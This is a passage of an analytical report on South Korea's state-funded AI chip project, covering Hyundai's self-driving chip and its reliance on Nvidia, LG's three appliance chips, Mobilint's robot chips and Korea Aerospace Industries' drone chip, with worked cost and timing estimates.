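Among these companies, Hyundai's direct alternatives to its supplier are those that sell to any carmaker, such as Nvidia, Texas Instruments and Qualcomm, which provides the driver-assistance computer in BMW's iX3. XPeng designs its Turing chip mainly for its own cars. Tesla also designs its own chips, and Samsung will manufacture AI6, the generation after next. XPeng and Tesla are more an example for Hyundai to follow than competitors to its supplier. A carmaker that writes its own driving software can design a chip with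 only the parts that software uses.

### Hyundai's commitments to Nvidia

Nvidia dates its partnership with Hyundai Motor Group to 2015. In October 2025 the group announced that it would build an "AI factory", a data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell processors, to train and test models for self-driving and other uses. In *Hyundai bets on Nvidia to reboot its autonomous driving ambitions*, Byun described Hyundai's own self-driving work at that point as still mostly at the pilot stage.

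Under plans detailed in September 2026, Hyundai will put Nvidia's computer and driving software into Level 2+ cars in the first half of 2028 and Level 2++ cars in the second half. Cars with Hyundai's own Atria software should follow in the second half of 2029. Hyundai, Kia, 42dot and the group's American robotaxi venture Motional are standardising their sensors around Hyperion 10, according to Lee.

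Atria goes on sale before the Korean chip is due, which is a problem for the chip because the first Atria cars will need another company's. Hyundai hasn't said whose, but Nvidia's is the obvious candidate, since the cars will already have sensors arranged for it. 42dot would then spend years fitting its software to Nvidia's hardware. To switch to the Korean chip, 42dot would have to convert its networks for HyperAccel's NPU, check that they still give the same results, and repeat much of the safety testing.

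Park Min-woo, who runs both 42dot and Hyundai's vehicle platform division, has said that Hyundai doesn't want to leave its fate to Nvidia. According to *자율주행없는 車 안팔린다* (최, 2026), the company will use Nvidia's technology for early production while its own engineers concentrate on Atria, and it will train Atria on data from the cars that use Nvidia's technology. Park was talking about software, and Hyundai could own its driving software and still buy every chip from Nvidia. His remarks are still the best argument that Hyundai wants a Korean chip.

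Recent trouble has probably made Hyundai more dependent on its American partner, Nvidia. On 2 December 2026, Hyundai failed a driving evaluation by a state testing institute and had to postpone its field demonstrations. *Hyundai's 2-track self-driving bid risks losing control of software future* (Lee, 2026) reports that Executive Chair Chung Euisun spoke of two to two and a half years before self-driving cars become much more common, a period that ends by mid-2029. An industry official told Lee that relying on Nvidia in the meantime was pragmatic but that foreign rivals could make a bigger leap in the same years. Under that pressure, Hyundai has little reason to adopt an untested chip. But if Atria is delayed by a year or more, the Korean chip has a better chance of being ready for it.

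Hyundai does buy Korean chips for other jobs. It uses LX Semicon's motor controller and selected Samsung's dashboard processor, and in January 2026 Hyundai Motor Group announced that the Korean firm DeepX would produce an AI chip for its robots. In October, Hyundai joined a task force of 24 companies and institutions that the ministry set up for car chips. LX Semicon is one of the eight chip designers in it, but HyperAccel isn't a member, according to 권 (2026), in *현대차·LG전자·SK키파운드리 '원팀'…車반도체 국산화 속도*. None of these cases involves the computer that drives the car, where a mistake is most dangerous and Nvidia is strongest.

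Whether the chip makes commercial sense may depend on how many cars use it. If it costs 100 billion won to develop and goes only into 200,000 Genesis cars a year for five years, development adds 100,000 won to the cost of each car, or about $73 at September's exchange rate. Hyundai and Kia together sell more than 7 million cars a year, and spreading the same cost over all of them for five years would add less than 3,000 won per car. State funding lowers Hyundai's share of the cost in both cases, but a Genesis-only chip would still need to be clearly cheaper than Nvidia's to justify the effort of switching.

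## The three home appliance chips

LG Electronics, the intended buyer of the three appliance chips, already designs an AI chip for its appliances, the DQ-C, and fitted more than a million of them in 2025, according to ETNews' *LG전자, 가전용 칩 '100만개' 돌파…반도체로 가전 영토 넓힌다* (2026). Because LG already uses its own chips and doesn't depend on an American supplier the way Hyundai does, the project's appliance chips have a better chance than the car chip of being used in products. It is less clear what the state's money adds, since LG might have done this work anyway.

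### What an appliance computes

LG uses the DQ-C in washing machines, dryers and air conditioners for AI control, speech recognition and analysis of how people use the machine. Most of these tasks need very little computing. An appliance that waits for a spoken wake word runs a small neural network on the sound from its microphone all day. If the network needs 10 million operations per check and runs 20 times a second, it uses 200 million operations per second, or 0.0002 TOPS. A refrigerator camera that identifies food might need 5 billion operations per picture. An NPU with a peak speed of 1.5 TOPS can do that in about 3 milliseconds, and users wouldn't notice even a delay of about a third of a second.

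A request such as "wash this gently, but finish before nine" is harder and may need a small language model. Memory speed limits how fast the model can write its answer, but arithmetic speed matters more while it first reads the request, any sensor readings and the state of other appliances. This is because it can process many input tokens each time it fetches a parameter. For a model with 3 billion parameters, reading 1,000 tokens takes about 6 trillion operations.

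ETNews' *LG전자, AI홈 SoC 풀 라인업 국산화…프리미엄부터 엔트리까지* (2026) describes the plans LG set out in August 2026 for three levels of appliance SoC. The last column shows how long each chip would take to read those 1,000 tokens at its full target speed.

| Level | Target speed | Intended products | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | 30 TOPS or more | Home hubs, service robots, smart mirrors, high-end home security cameras | 0.2 seconds |
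| Mid-range | 10 TOPS | None named | 0.6 seconds |
| Entry | 1.5 TOPS | Refrigerators, washing machines, ovens, wall panels, smart switches | 4 seconds |

The premium chip should run small language models and models that interpret images and text together. LG wants it to recognise gestures in three dimensions, and to combine speech, video and sensor data to work out what people in the room are doing, what they want and how they feel. The mid-range chip should handle fairly complex models while costing less and using less power than the premium chip.

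These are probably the three appliance chips in the ministry's roadmap. The number matches, LG set out its plan less than two months after the ministry's call for proposals, and both involve Korean fabless companies designing chips to LG's requirements.

### Why cost and power matter more than speed

ETNews cites cost, power use and heat as reasons for LG to design three chips instead of using the premium one in every appliance. If the premium chip and its memory cost 10,000 won more than the entry version, using them in a million washing machines a year would cost LG an extra 10 billion won. The machines would not wash any better, since the entry chip can already control the motor and recognise simple commands.

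Power matters even though most appliances plug into the wall. A 25-watt chip such as Mobilint's ARIES would use 219 kilowatt-hours a year if it ran continuously, while a large refrigerator often uses 300 to 400. European Union rules limit a washing machine on standby to 2 watts if it stays connected to a network. Designers can reduce power use with always-on sensing, in which a tiny circuit monitors sound or images and switches on the rest of the chip only when it detects something. At 10 milliwatts, that circuit would use less than 0.1 kilowatt-hours a year.

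### The money

The appliance work will receive 90.1 billion won over 54 months, 김 reported in June 2026, including 18.8 billion in 2026. 김 describes the whole sum as government support, so it is very probably state money, with the companies' contribution on top. If companies pay about 36 percent of the cost here, as they do across the project, the total is considerably larger:

90.1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 141 billion won

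The state's share is about 30 billion won per chip, half the average for the project's other seven items. A smaller budget makes sense because a washing machine chip doesn't need the safety certification of a driving computer, and the designers can start from the DQ-C.

Appliances also spread the development cost over more units. At 47 billion won per chip design, including the companies' estimated share, development would add 9,400 won to each unit if LG used a million a year for five years. At five million a year, it would add about 1,900 won. In the earlier example of a chip used only in Genesis cars, development added 100,000 won per car.

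### Who designs which chip

LG specifies what its products need, and fabless companies develop chips based on the DQ-C. LG also plans to work with start-ups on a common software platform so that the same AI models and services can run on different chips.

Reports differ on how many companies are designing chips and how many chips each is designing. In August 전 counted two appliance tasks under LG, one for Mobilint and one for HyperAccel, which also designs the NPU for Hyundai's car chip. On the same day ZDNet Korea reported in a headline that CoAsia SEMI, a Korean design house, would develop two AI SoCs in a task led by LG called "AI Home". If Mobilint's and HyperAccel's tasks produce one chip each and CoAsia SEMI's two are separate, there would be four chips, one more than in the roadmap.

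Mobilint announced that it leads chip development in three robot tasks but is only a joint research partner in AI Home (전, 2026, *모빌린트, LG·두산·대동과 '온디바이스 AI 칩' 공동 개발*). It will adapt on-device AI to the speed, power and cost limits of each LG product. It is therefore probably contributing an NPU design or software to another company's chip.

That leaves two SoCs from CoAsia SEMI and one from HyperAccel, which matches the roadmap's total. HyperAccel's experience with language models would suit the premium chip, and CoAsia SEMI would then have the mid-range and entry chips. However, InternetUA's *LG може доручити Samsung виробництво чипів для розумного дому* (2026), which relays a report from the Korean trade outlet TheElec, describes both of CoAsia SEMI's SoCs as ultra-low-power chips for always-on sensing. A 10-TOPS chip for complex models doesn't seem to fit that description, unless a small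 part of it stays on while the rest is in sleep mode.

The funding structure doesn't show who is designing each of the three chips either. 김 writes that the appliance work has three sub-tasks, but one of them could be for the common software instead of a chip. InternetUA puts the funding for the CoAsia SEMI project at about 1 billion hryvnias (roughly 30 billion won), a third of the appliance budget. That share would make sense if both of the project's SoCs belonged to a single sub-task, so the reports can be reconciled with a total of three chips.

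According to InternetUA, Samsung Foundry will manufacture CoAsia SEMI's two SoCs. Samsung is LG's main Korean rival in appliances, and LG has mostly used the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, even for earlier state-funded projects.

LG could probably have designed all three chips itself. Its chip design centre grew out of a laboratory founded in 1992 and has about 500 employees, according to Asia Economy. *LG전자, TSMC 공정 기반 디자인 서비스 본격화* (전, 2026) reports that in June 2026 LG began offering to design chips for other companies on TSMC's processes, a business like that of the American firms Broadcom and Marvell. The subsidy may therefore move design work from LG to smaller Korean companies more than it creates new chips.

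That would still serve the ministry's aim of strengthening the fabless sector. But a chip derived from LG's design and fitted to LG's products may be hard to sell to anyone else, either because LG owns part of the design or because rivals don't want it. The fabless company would then have gained experience and one large customer, but it would depend on LG's next order.

### The chip that is due early

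The ministry plans to have one of the appliance chips made at least a year ahead of the original schedule, 장 and 박 report. Neither says which chip it is or gives the old or new date. The ministry's 2025 schedule called for prototypes in 2028 and finished chips in 2030, so the change could mean a prototype in 2027 or a finished chip in 2029.

The entry chip is the most likely candidate because it is the simplest and probably the closest to the DQ-C. Samsung also plans eight prototype runs in 2027 on its 14- and 28-nanometre processes. These older, cheaper processes would suit a 1.5-TOPS chip. If LG puts the chip in a washing machine by 2029, the project will have a product on sale before its funding ends, and the designers of the other two chips can learn from any faults.

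### What appliance makers use now

The DQ-C first appeared in a washing machine and a dryer in July 2023. LG now uses the series in more than 100 models and expects to fit several million chips in 2026, up from about 100,000 a year not long ago. But the rollout has been slower than LG once planned. According to ETNews' *Participating AICAS 2022, unveils their roadmap*, LG showed an earlier AI chip, the LG8111, and a microcontroller, the LG8211, in 2022 and intended to put its own AI chips in all its household appliances from the second half of that year.

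LG also planned to develop a successor to the DQ-C with Tenstorrent, a North American chip designer, according to Asia Economy's *After Developing On-Device AI Chip 'DQ-C'*. The new chip would use chiplets, small pieces of silicon that a manufacturer combines in one package. LG could then adapt the chip to different appliances, for example by adding a faster NPU for a home hub and leaving it out for an oven. LG said the two companies would look for ways to use their designs in appliances, smart homes and vehicles. It is unclear how much of that work will go into the Korean chips, or whether LG will continue both lines.

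At the cheap end, the new chips have to compete with ordinary microcontrollers. 류 (2026) reports in *AI가전, 중소·생활가전까지 확산…싸고 가벼운 AI 칩 수요 커진다* that makers of induction cookers and ventilation units are adding AI functions without an NPU. 류 cites a forecast from the market research firm ABI Research that shipments of chips that run very small AI models, excluding those in phones and PCs, will grow 37 percent a year from 2026 and pass 4.1 billion in 2031. Buyers in this market care mostly about price, so LG's entry chip will need to do something useful that a microcontroller can't to justify its added cost.

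Samsung is using software to add AI features to some older appliances without new chips. It is updating refrigerators and washing machines, including some that are five years old, to version 10.0 of its Tizen operating system. Their owners will get the AI services and the Bixby voice assistant from its 2026 models, according to 류 (2026), in *삼성, 5년된 냉장고·세탁기에도 최신 AI 접목*. Samsung can't change the chips in those machines, so the new services have to run on the old processors or on its servers.

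The ministry also hopes that Korean chips and platforms will reduce dependence on foreign technology. 김 places this aim in the context of competition between Samsung, LG, Google and Amazon to control the smart home. Google's and Amazon's assistants can operate appliances from many manufacturers and run mostly on the two companies' own servers. Samsung has even built Google's Gemini model into a refrigerator to help it recognise food.

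A Korean chip wouldn't do much by itself to reduce this kind of dependence. If a family controls its LG air conditioner by talking to an Amazon speaker, Amazon's software still interprets the request, whatever chip is in the air conditioner. LG's plans for its ThinQ software platform are more relevant. ThinQ is meant to run heating and cooling, air cleaning, cooking and laundry in sequence, based on what people at home are doing, and to manage the household's energy use. A premium chip in an LG home hub could interpret requests for all of those appliances without Google or Amazon, but only in homes where people choose LG's hub over the speaker they already own.

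## The chips for humanoid, factory and farm robots

LG Electronics is also the intended buyer of the project's humanoid chip. Mobilint, a small company, leads the development of that chip and of the chips for Doosan Robotics' collaborative arm and Daedong's unmanned farm machine. All three robot makers preferred Mobilint, an industry source told 전. Mobilint also has a part in LG's appliance task, which brings its total to four tasks, more than any other participant. It had 120 to 130 employees in August 2026 and earned its revenue mainly from servers, according to Kim (2026), in *The Next Battleground After AI Semiconductors Is On-Premises*.

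### How the robots' needs differ

LG wants a humanoid for everyday spaces that can tidy up, carry things, serve and use tools, according to 곽 (2026), in *NC AI, 휴머노이드 AI 기술개발 사업 참여*. This requires a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images, an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and usually the current position of the robot's joints, and outputs the robot's next movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on pictures and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. The earlier training helps the robot deal with objects that don't appear in those recordings.

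Robot recordings are scarce because people usually have to steer a robot by hand to make them. NC AI, another member of LG's consortium, will convert human movements into training data for the robot, adjusting them for the differences between human and robot bodies.

The chip has to run other software alongside the VLA model. 전 lists a vision-language model that interprets the surroundings, and software for object recognition, movement, speech and sensor data, all running at the same time on one battery.

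A walking humanoid also has to keep its balance, which needs much faster control. A robot whose centre of mass is one metre above the floor falls roughly like an upside-down pendulum, with a small lean growing by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.32 seconds, so balance controllers often make hundreds of corrections a second. LG may avoid much of this problem because CLOiD, the home robot it showed in January 2026, has two arms on a wheeled base.

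Doosan's arm stands in a factory and runs on mains power, so predictable reactions to people matter more than balance or battery life. Safety calculations for industrial robots commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. If the arm is moving towards that person at 0.5 metres per second, the gap closes by 21 centimetres every 100 milliseconds. If the vision system normally reacts in 50 milliseconds but occasionally takes 250, the arm must always allow an extra 42 centimetres to start slowing down, because nobody can predict the slow reactions. A chip that always took 100 milliseconds would let the arm work closer to people. Collaborative arms already have separate safety controllers, so the AI chip probably won't be responsible for the emergency stop.

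Daedong's machine moves slowly. At 5 km/h it covers 14 centimetres in 100 milliseconds, but it has to work in dust, summer heat and places with a poor mobile connection. A fan would draw in dust, so the chip has to lose its heat through a sealed case. Suppose each watt warms the chip 1.5 °C above the surrounding air, and the chip has to stay below 105 °C. Next to an engine on a hot day, where the air might reach 60 °C, the limit is:

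(105 − 60) ÷ 1.5 = 30 watts

On a 20 °C day the same chip could use 57 watts. The designers have to plan for hot days, so the farm chip may have to run at half that power.

### A timing budget for the humanoid

Mobilint hasn't published a target speed for the humanoid chip, but its existing ARIES chip gives an idea of the difficulty. Mobilint rates ARIES at 80 TOPS and 25 watts. Take a VLA model with 3 billion parameters of 4 bits each, the same size as the language model in the earlier example. The robot has three cameras, and the model turns each picture into 256 tokens. With the instruction, that makes about 800 tokens, and each needs 6 billion operations:

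800 × 6 billion = 4.8 trillion operations

4.8 trillion ÷ 80 trillion per second = 60 milliseconds

A smaller network with 300 million parameters then works out the next 50 movements. It starts from random values and improves them in ten passes. Each pass needs 0.15 gigabytes of parameters, which ARIES can fetch at 66 gigabytes per second:

10 × 0.15 ÷ 66 ≈ 23 milliseconds

The whole calculation takes at least 83 milliseconds, so the robot can make a new plan at most about 12 times a second. Chips rarely reach their peak speed, and at half that speed the calculation would take 143 milliseconds. Either is fast enough for putting a cup in a sink. If the robot makes 50 movements a second, each plan lasts one second, so the arms can keep moving while the chip works out the next plan.

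Some earlier VLA models output each joint position as a separate token. For two arms with 16 joints in total, ARIES would have to read all 3 billion parameters 16 times, which would take 364 milliseconds per movement. The choice of model can therefore affect the time per movement more than doubling the chip's speed would.

Sharing a chip becomes dangerous when the robot has to balance. A balance controller that makes 500 corrections a second makes about 41 during those 83 milliseconds, so it can't wait for the VLA model to finish. The designers can run the controller on a separate processor, or reserve part of the NPU and the memory for it. 전 reports that LG and Mobilint plan to test whether running several models at once delays the robot's movements. They also plan to test the module's power use and heat on a battery, its operation over long periods, and its resistance to vibration and shocks.

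Software can reduce the chip's workload. *Nota Inc. to Lead Humanoid AI Optimization* (Yun, 2026) reports that the Korean company Nota will shrink the VLA model and adapt it to Mobilint's NPU in a separate sub-project. One of its methods, token compression, merges or drops parts of the picture that add little. Halving the 800 tokens would save 30 milliseconds in the example above. Nota also plans to store parameters in fewer bits (quantization), remove the least useful ones (pruning) and train a small model to imitate a larger one (knowledge distillation). All of these methods can make the model less accurate, which is riskier in a humanoid than in a chatbot because the robot could, for example, drop a hot pan.

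### Mobilint before the project

Mobilint's chief executive, Shin Dong-joo, began NPU research at KAIST in 2013 or 2014, finished a doctorate on low-power AI processors in 2018 and founded the company a year later. By September 2024, it had two chips to demonstrate at a trade event in Silicon Valley, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Mobilint*. ARIES is an accelerator, which does the AI arithmetic for a separate main processor. REGULUS is an SoC that can run a small device by itself, and Mobilint rates it at 10 TOPS and about 3 watts. At 10 TOPS, REGULUS would take almost half a second to read the 800 tokens in the example.

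World Economic Forum's *MOBILINT* lists robots, drones, security cameras and kiosks among the uses for REGULUS and reports that the company has entered mass production. Mobilint's best-documented customers are outside robotics. It is supplying AI servers for a project covering 4,000 motorway cameras, according to 이데일리's *고속도로 CCTV 4000대에 국산 AI 반도체…모빌린트, AI 추론 시장 공략* (2026). Shin told Kim that replacing all of the country's cameras isn't practical, so it makes more sense to put AI servers in the control centres that receive the video.

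In June 2026 Mobilint signed memorandums of understanding with ADLINK and Getac, two Taiwanese makers of industrial and rugged computers, 전 reported. In October South Korea's Nuri rocket launched a small satellite carrying a REGULUS-based board. *모빌린트 NPU, 누리호 탑승…K-AI 반도체 최초 우주 진출* (장, 2026) describes the chip as the first NPU developed by a Korean company to go into space on a satellite. A launch is a good test of resistance to vibration, which also matters for the farm machine, but it shows little about whether a robot maker can build the chip into a product at a reasonable price.

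REGULUS also contains foreign technology. Peddie (2026), in *Ceva IP drives Mobilint edge chip*, reports that Mobilint's edge chip is the first in production to use the NeuPro NPU design from Ceva, an American licensor of semiconductor IP. Ceva (2026) identifies the chip as REGULUS. This is hard to reconcile with Korean descriptions of a home-grown NPU, unless REGULUS combines Ceva's design with Mobilint's own. Licensing is normal in the industry and doesn't make the chip worse. But if the robot chips use the same design, Mobilint will owe Ceva money for part of what the ministry calls a Korean AI chip.

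### What Mobilint has agreed to develop

Mobilint used to design a chip before looking for customers, but the robot makers now give it their requirements at the start. 전 describes Mobilint's part in each task, and other reports name some of its partners.

| Robot | Manufacturer | Mobilint's part | Partners named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | LG Electronics | NPU and accelerator chip, small module, software | Nota for model compression, NC AI for movement data |
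| Collaborative arm | Doosan Robotics | AI chip and software development kit | None |
| Farm machine | Daedong | AI chip and development environment | Probably Semifive for detailed design and production |

The humanoid task is the only one with much published detail. Mobilint wants to provide a complete computing module so that robot makers can spend less time on integration. It will take functional safety and cybersecurity requirements into account during development. The task's official name includes the word "accelerator." An accelerator is closer to ARIES than to a complete robot SoC, so LG would still need a main processor next to it.

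Semifive, a Korean company that develops custom chips for other companies, announced its contract with Mobilint in October 2026. The chip is for "applications such as agricultural robots" that work outdoors with limited access to servers, according to Design & Reuse's *SEMIFIVE Signs Turnkey Contract with Mobilint to Develop Robotics AI Chip*. That description fits Daedong's machine best, though it could also cover other robots. Mobilint will set the performance targets and specifications, and Semifive will handle everything else, from detailed design to packaging, testing and mass production.

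The chip will use LPDDR6, the latest low-power memory standard. The companies haven't announced the chip's speed in TOPS or how many memory data lines it will have. If it has 96 lines, each running at the standard's entry speed of 10.7 gigabits per second, the memory would deliver about 114 gigabytes per second after overhead, 1.7 times as much as ARIES gets.

Neither the ministry nor the companies have published a budget for any of the three tasks. If each received the average for the project's seven non-appliance items, about 60 billion won, the state would spend about 180 billion won on them. Mobilint would get only part of that, since the humanoid task alone also involves LG, Nota and NC AI.

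The only deadline the three chips share is 2030, the date set in the roadmap. 이 and colleagues found that comparable chips took an average of 3.5 years to develop in state research projects and about five years as commercial products. They concluded that a chip for physical AI begun in 2026 could reach the market in 2031. The robot chips are on almost exactly that schedule, which leaves no time for a failed prototype.

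In July 2026, Shin and other industry figures described the next two to three years as crucial for South Korea in physical AI (Chiang, 2026, *Mobilint touts NPU for physical AI*). That period ends between mid-2028 and mid-2029, before the robot chips are due. Mobilint can sell REGULUS in the meantime, but if Shin is right, the state-funded chips will reach a market that other suppliers have already divided up.

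### Four tasks in one small company

Having Mobilint design the chips for all three robots makes economic sense if the chips have a lot in common. All three robots need to interpret camera images and use them to control movement. Mobilint could use the same NPU design and model-conversion software for each, and perhaps the same module.

A rough calculation shows what this could save. With the companies' usual 36 percent on top of the state's 60 billion won, each task would cost about 94 billion won, or 281 billion for three. Suppose 60 percent of that work is the same for every robot and Mobilint has to do it only once:

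(0.6 × 94) + 3 × (0.4 × 94) ≈ 169 billion won

That is 40 percent less, a saving that matters more for robots than for appliances because robots sell in much smaller numbers. If Doosan used 5,000 chips a year for five years, a separate design would add 3.8 million won to the cost of each arm, about $2,750 at September's exchange rate.

Chiplets could make it easier to share an NPU design across the robots. The Semifive chip will support UCIe-S, a standard for connecting chiplets, so Mobilint could combine the same NPU chiplet with different processors and sensor connections for each robot. The company hasn't announced such a plan, and the roadmap still lists three separate chips.

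A serious fault in the shared NPU would delay three of the project's eight chips at once. The shared design may also not suit any of the three machines very well, because the arm needs consistent timing, the farm machine needs to stay cool, and the humanoid needs as much speed as its battery allows.

Mobilint's small size is the more immediate worry. If half of its roughly 125 employees worked on the project, each of the four tasks would have about 16 people. Each team would have to cover chip design, software and testing while the other employees ran the server business. In a headline on 20 March 2026, ZDNet Korea called Mobilint the project's dark horse and asked whether it could overcome barriers in capital and marketing.

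Money has since become less of a problem. Kim reports that Mobilint raised 70 billion won in 2026, about 137 times its 2024 sales. If each employee costs 100 million won a year, its staff cost about 12.5 billion won a year, so the money would cover more than five years of salaries. But Mobilint must also pay for semiconductor IP, design software and prototypes to develop an advanced chip, and a second prototype of even one chip could use up much of the money.

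Shin's account of the business gives a stronger reason for caution than the headcount. Shin told Kim that on-device chips are harder than data centre chips and only look easy because their market hasn't opened up yet. Shin described an accelerator as large but simple, and an SoC for a robot as a combination of dozens of different circuit designs. Shin also said that two teams of 100 people would struggle to work together as closely as an AI chip requires. Mobilint therefore can't solve its staffing problem just by hiring quickly.

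This probably explains the Semifive contract. Handing over the detailed design lets a small team focus on the NPU and its software, but Semifive's engineers, not Mobilint's, will gain much of the experience of building a robot chip. On balance, the concentration looks reasonable as long as Mobilint reuses its designs and leaves the rest to partners, because three unrelated chips would be too much for a company of this size.

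### Nvidia's lead in robot computers

The main competitors are Nvidia's Jetson modules, which combine a CPU, a GPU and memory on a small board. The table compares two of them with Korean chips already on the market, using the designers' own ratings and Samil PwC's memory figures for ARIES.

| Product | Peak AI speed | Power | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson T5000 (Thor), Nvidia | 2,070 TOPS on 4-bit numbers | 40–130 W | 273 GB/s |
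| Jetson Orin Nano Super, Nvidia | 67 TOPS | 7–25 W | 102 GB/s |
| ARIES, Mobilint | 80 TOPS | 25 W | 66 GB/s |
| DX-M1, DeepX | 25 TOPS | about 5 W | Not compared |
| REGULUS, Mobilint | 10 TOPS | about 3 W | Not compared |

A low-power chip lets a robot work longer on each charge. With a 1,000 watt-hour battery and motors that use 400 watts on average, a humanoid would run for about 2 hours 21 minutes with a 25-watt computer and 1 hour 53 minutes with a 130-watt one.

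But energy per task is the fair comparison. The T5000 could run the VLA example in about 11 milliseconds, against 83 for ARIES. At full power, it would use 1.4 joules per plan and ARIES would use 2.1, not counting the main processor that ARIES also needs. Peak figures overstate the performance of both chips, but ARIES isn't clearly more efficient at this kind of work, and the humanoid chip will have to be much better than ARIES to give LG a reason to switch. Mobilint has already built an ARIES-class product for larger models, the MLX-A1 box. DIGITIMES's *Mobilint Brings Award-Winning Edge AI Hardware to the Global Stage* lists its weight as 1.3 kilograms and its power limit as 70 watts, well within the range of Jetson products.

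Nvidia's advantage is even larger in software. Most developers train robot models on Nvidia processors in a data centre, and Jetson uses the same CUDA programming system, so a finished model usually needs few changes to run in the robot. Nvidia also provides simulators and GR00T, a VLA model for humanoids. Its Cosmos system, trained on 20 million hours of video, simulates the physical world. 이 and colleagues name GR00T and Cosmos as leading examples of the full cycle from sensing to action.

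Engineers have to convert a model before running it on an NPU. If the model contains an operation that the NPU doesn't support, they have to rewrite that part or run it on a slower processor. Mobilint's development kit supports more than 490 AI models, according to the World Economic Forum. That helps with established object-recognition models, but VLA models change quickly, and robot makers will want to use new ones as they come out.

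Mobilint is making progress on compatibility. In August 2026 the maintainers of Ray, a popular open-source program for spreading AI work over many servers, added automatic support for Mobilint's NPUs, according to 권 (2026), *모빌린트 NPU, 글로벌 AI 플랫폼 'Ray' 공식 코드에 반영*. This helps Mobilint's server customers more than LG, since a humanoid has only one or a few chips to manage.

The Korean chip could compete on price, but only at high volumes. Nvidia launched the T5000 at $2,999 a unit, or about 4.1 million won, for orders of 1,000 or more. Developing the Korean chip would cost an estimated 94 billion won per task. 이 and colleagues cite a Citi forecast of roughly 1 million humanoids worldwide in 2030 and 13 million in 2035. If LG had 1 percent of the 2030 total, or 10,000 robots, development alone would add 9.4 million won to each robot. With 1 percent of the 12 million robots added by 2035, it would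 add only about 780,000 won. The subsidy covers most of this cost, so the chip could be cheap for LG well before it was commercially viable without state support.

DeepX, a Korean rival, isn't among the chip designers named for the three robot tasks. Its DX-M1 is too small for a large VLA model but can recognise objects on about 5 watts. DeepX also once looked to the LG group for customers, and in June 2024 its chief executive, Kim Nok-won, expected to show a chip for the mobile operator LG Uplus the following year, according to Asia Economy's *DeepX Expands On-Device AI Semiconductor Business*. Its better-known robot customer is now Hyundai Motor Group.

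Hyundai's humanoid maker, Boston Dynamics, uses Jetson Thor, so the group is buying both kinds of chip. A similar split could suit LG. Mobilint's accelerator could handle vision and speech at low power while an Nvidia module runs the largest model, at least in the first robots. LG would still depend on Nvidia, but Mobilint would have a product in which its chip already works, which Shin told Kim is what customers value most when they choose a chip. Chip companies asked for the same thing at a parliamentary forum in July 2026, according to 안 (2026), in *피지컬 AI 뜨자 판 커진 AI칩…"K-AP 사업 육성해야"*. They wanted large trials in real robots, drones and factories, and commercial orders they could show to the next customer.

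## The drone chip for Korea Aerospace Industries

On 30 July 2026 the industry ministry named Korea Aerospace Industries (KAI), the country's main aircraft maker, as preferred bidder for the defence part of the project, a chip for military drones. This let KAI start negotiating the contract. *국산 AI칩 단 무인기 나온다…KAI, ‘피지컬 AI’ 첫발* (류, 2026) puts the value of this part at 95.3 billion won over five years, or about $70 million at September's exchange rate. Summaries of the project published in February 2026 mentioned cars, appliances and robots but not the drone chip.

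That is about 12 percent of the project's budget. KAI's share is undisclosed, and 류 doesn't say whether the total includes company money. It probably does, because an average item outside the appliance group would cost about 94 billion won with the companies' contribution. If so, the state would pay about 61 billion won.

### A drone, a control system and a chip

The money has to cover much more than a chip. KAI leads the first and third of the three parts, which together cover developing, integrating and testing a fast, expendable drone and its autonomous control system. A Korean fabless company leads the second part, the SoC for the control system. KAI will test the result in a drone it is developing itself.

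An expendable drone is one that its owner is prepared to lose. Armed forces use such drones to carry warheads, to scout, and to act as decoys. 류 doesn't give the name or mission of this particular drone.

If the three parts were funded equally, the drone chip would receive about 32 billion won, a third less than the estimated 47 billion for each appliance chip. Drones also sell in far smaller numbers than washing machines. If the armed forces bought 1,000 drones a year for five years, developing the chip would add about 6.4 million won to the cost of each, which is a lot for equipment they expect to lose.

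전 names Supergate and Gaonchips as the companies responsible for the chip but doesn't explain how they divide the work. Supergate is probably the fabless company in charge, because Arm's *Supergate* describes it as a designer of custom SoCs. Gaonchips, the design house also working on Hyundai's car chip, would then prepare the layout. Samsung will manufacture the chip. It had already agreed in November 2025 to work with KAI on AI and radio-frequency chips for defence, according to AJP's *KAI, Samsung team up to develop AI chips for defense systems*.

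Supergate's earlier products have little in common with one another. In February 2023 it received the first samples of a microcontroller for home electronics, toys and robots. The chip used an NPU design licensed from AiM Future, according to Embedded Computing Design's *Supergate*. Supergate later took over the technology for a supercomputer accelerator from the research institute ETRI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SuperGate Transfers Accelerator Technology for Supercomputers from ETRI*.

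The closest match for a drone is a self-driving chip that its developer, 수퍼게이트 (2024), listed as in development. It has five NPUs and 24 CPUs, supports eight cameras, and runs at 160 TOPS. At 30 images a second from each camera, it could perform at most about 670 billion operations on each image, less than half as many as the NPU in Hyundai's Atria test cars. A drone chip could reuse parts of this design, but there is no evidence yet that KAI's will.

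Supergate also leads a 26.5 billion won science ministry project to build low-power on-device AI chips from chiplets over about four years. It plans an Arm-based processor on TSMC's 5-nanometre process, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Supergate Wins 26.5 Billion KRW National Project for Chiplet-Based AI Semiconductor Technology*. Supergate could reuse some of the logic and software for KAI's chip, but not the layout, because Samsung makes that chip on a different process. This would explain why Supergate needs Gaonchips.

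### Flying without a link

A jammer drowns out the operator's signal with a stronger one on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so if the operator is 20 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 2 kilometres away, the jammer's signal is 100 times stronger when it reaches the drone. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency help, but the problem gets worse as the drone approaches a defended target. Hills can also block the link when the drone flies low.

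Jammers can also block satellite navigation. The drone can then estimate its position from its own acceleration, but small errors grow quickly. With a constant, uncorrected error of 0.01 metres per second squared, its estimate would be off by 450 metres after five minutes:

½ × 0.01 × 300² = 450 metres

To correct this, the drone can compare its camera images with stored pictures of the ground. This takes a lot of image processing, which the drone has to do on board if it has no data link.

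Even a working link may be too slow. Through a geostationary satellite, a picture travels about 72,000 kilometres to the operator and the command travels the same distance back, a round trip of 0.48 seconds at the speed of light. A drone flying at 200 metres per second would cover 96 metres in that time, and another 400 if the operator took two seconds to decide. If a chip on board interpreted the picture in 50 milliseconds, the drone would cover only 10 metres.

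### What military use adds

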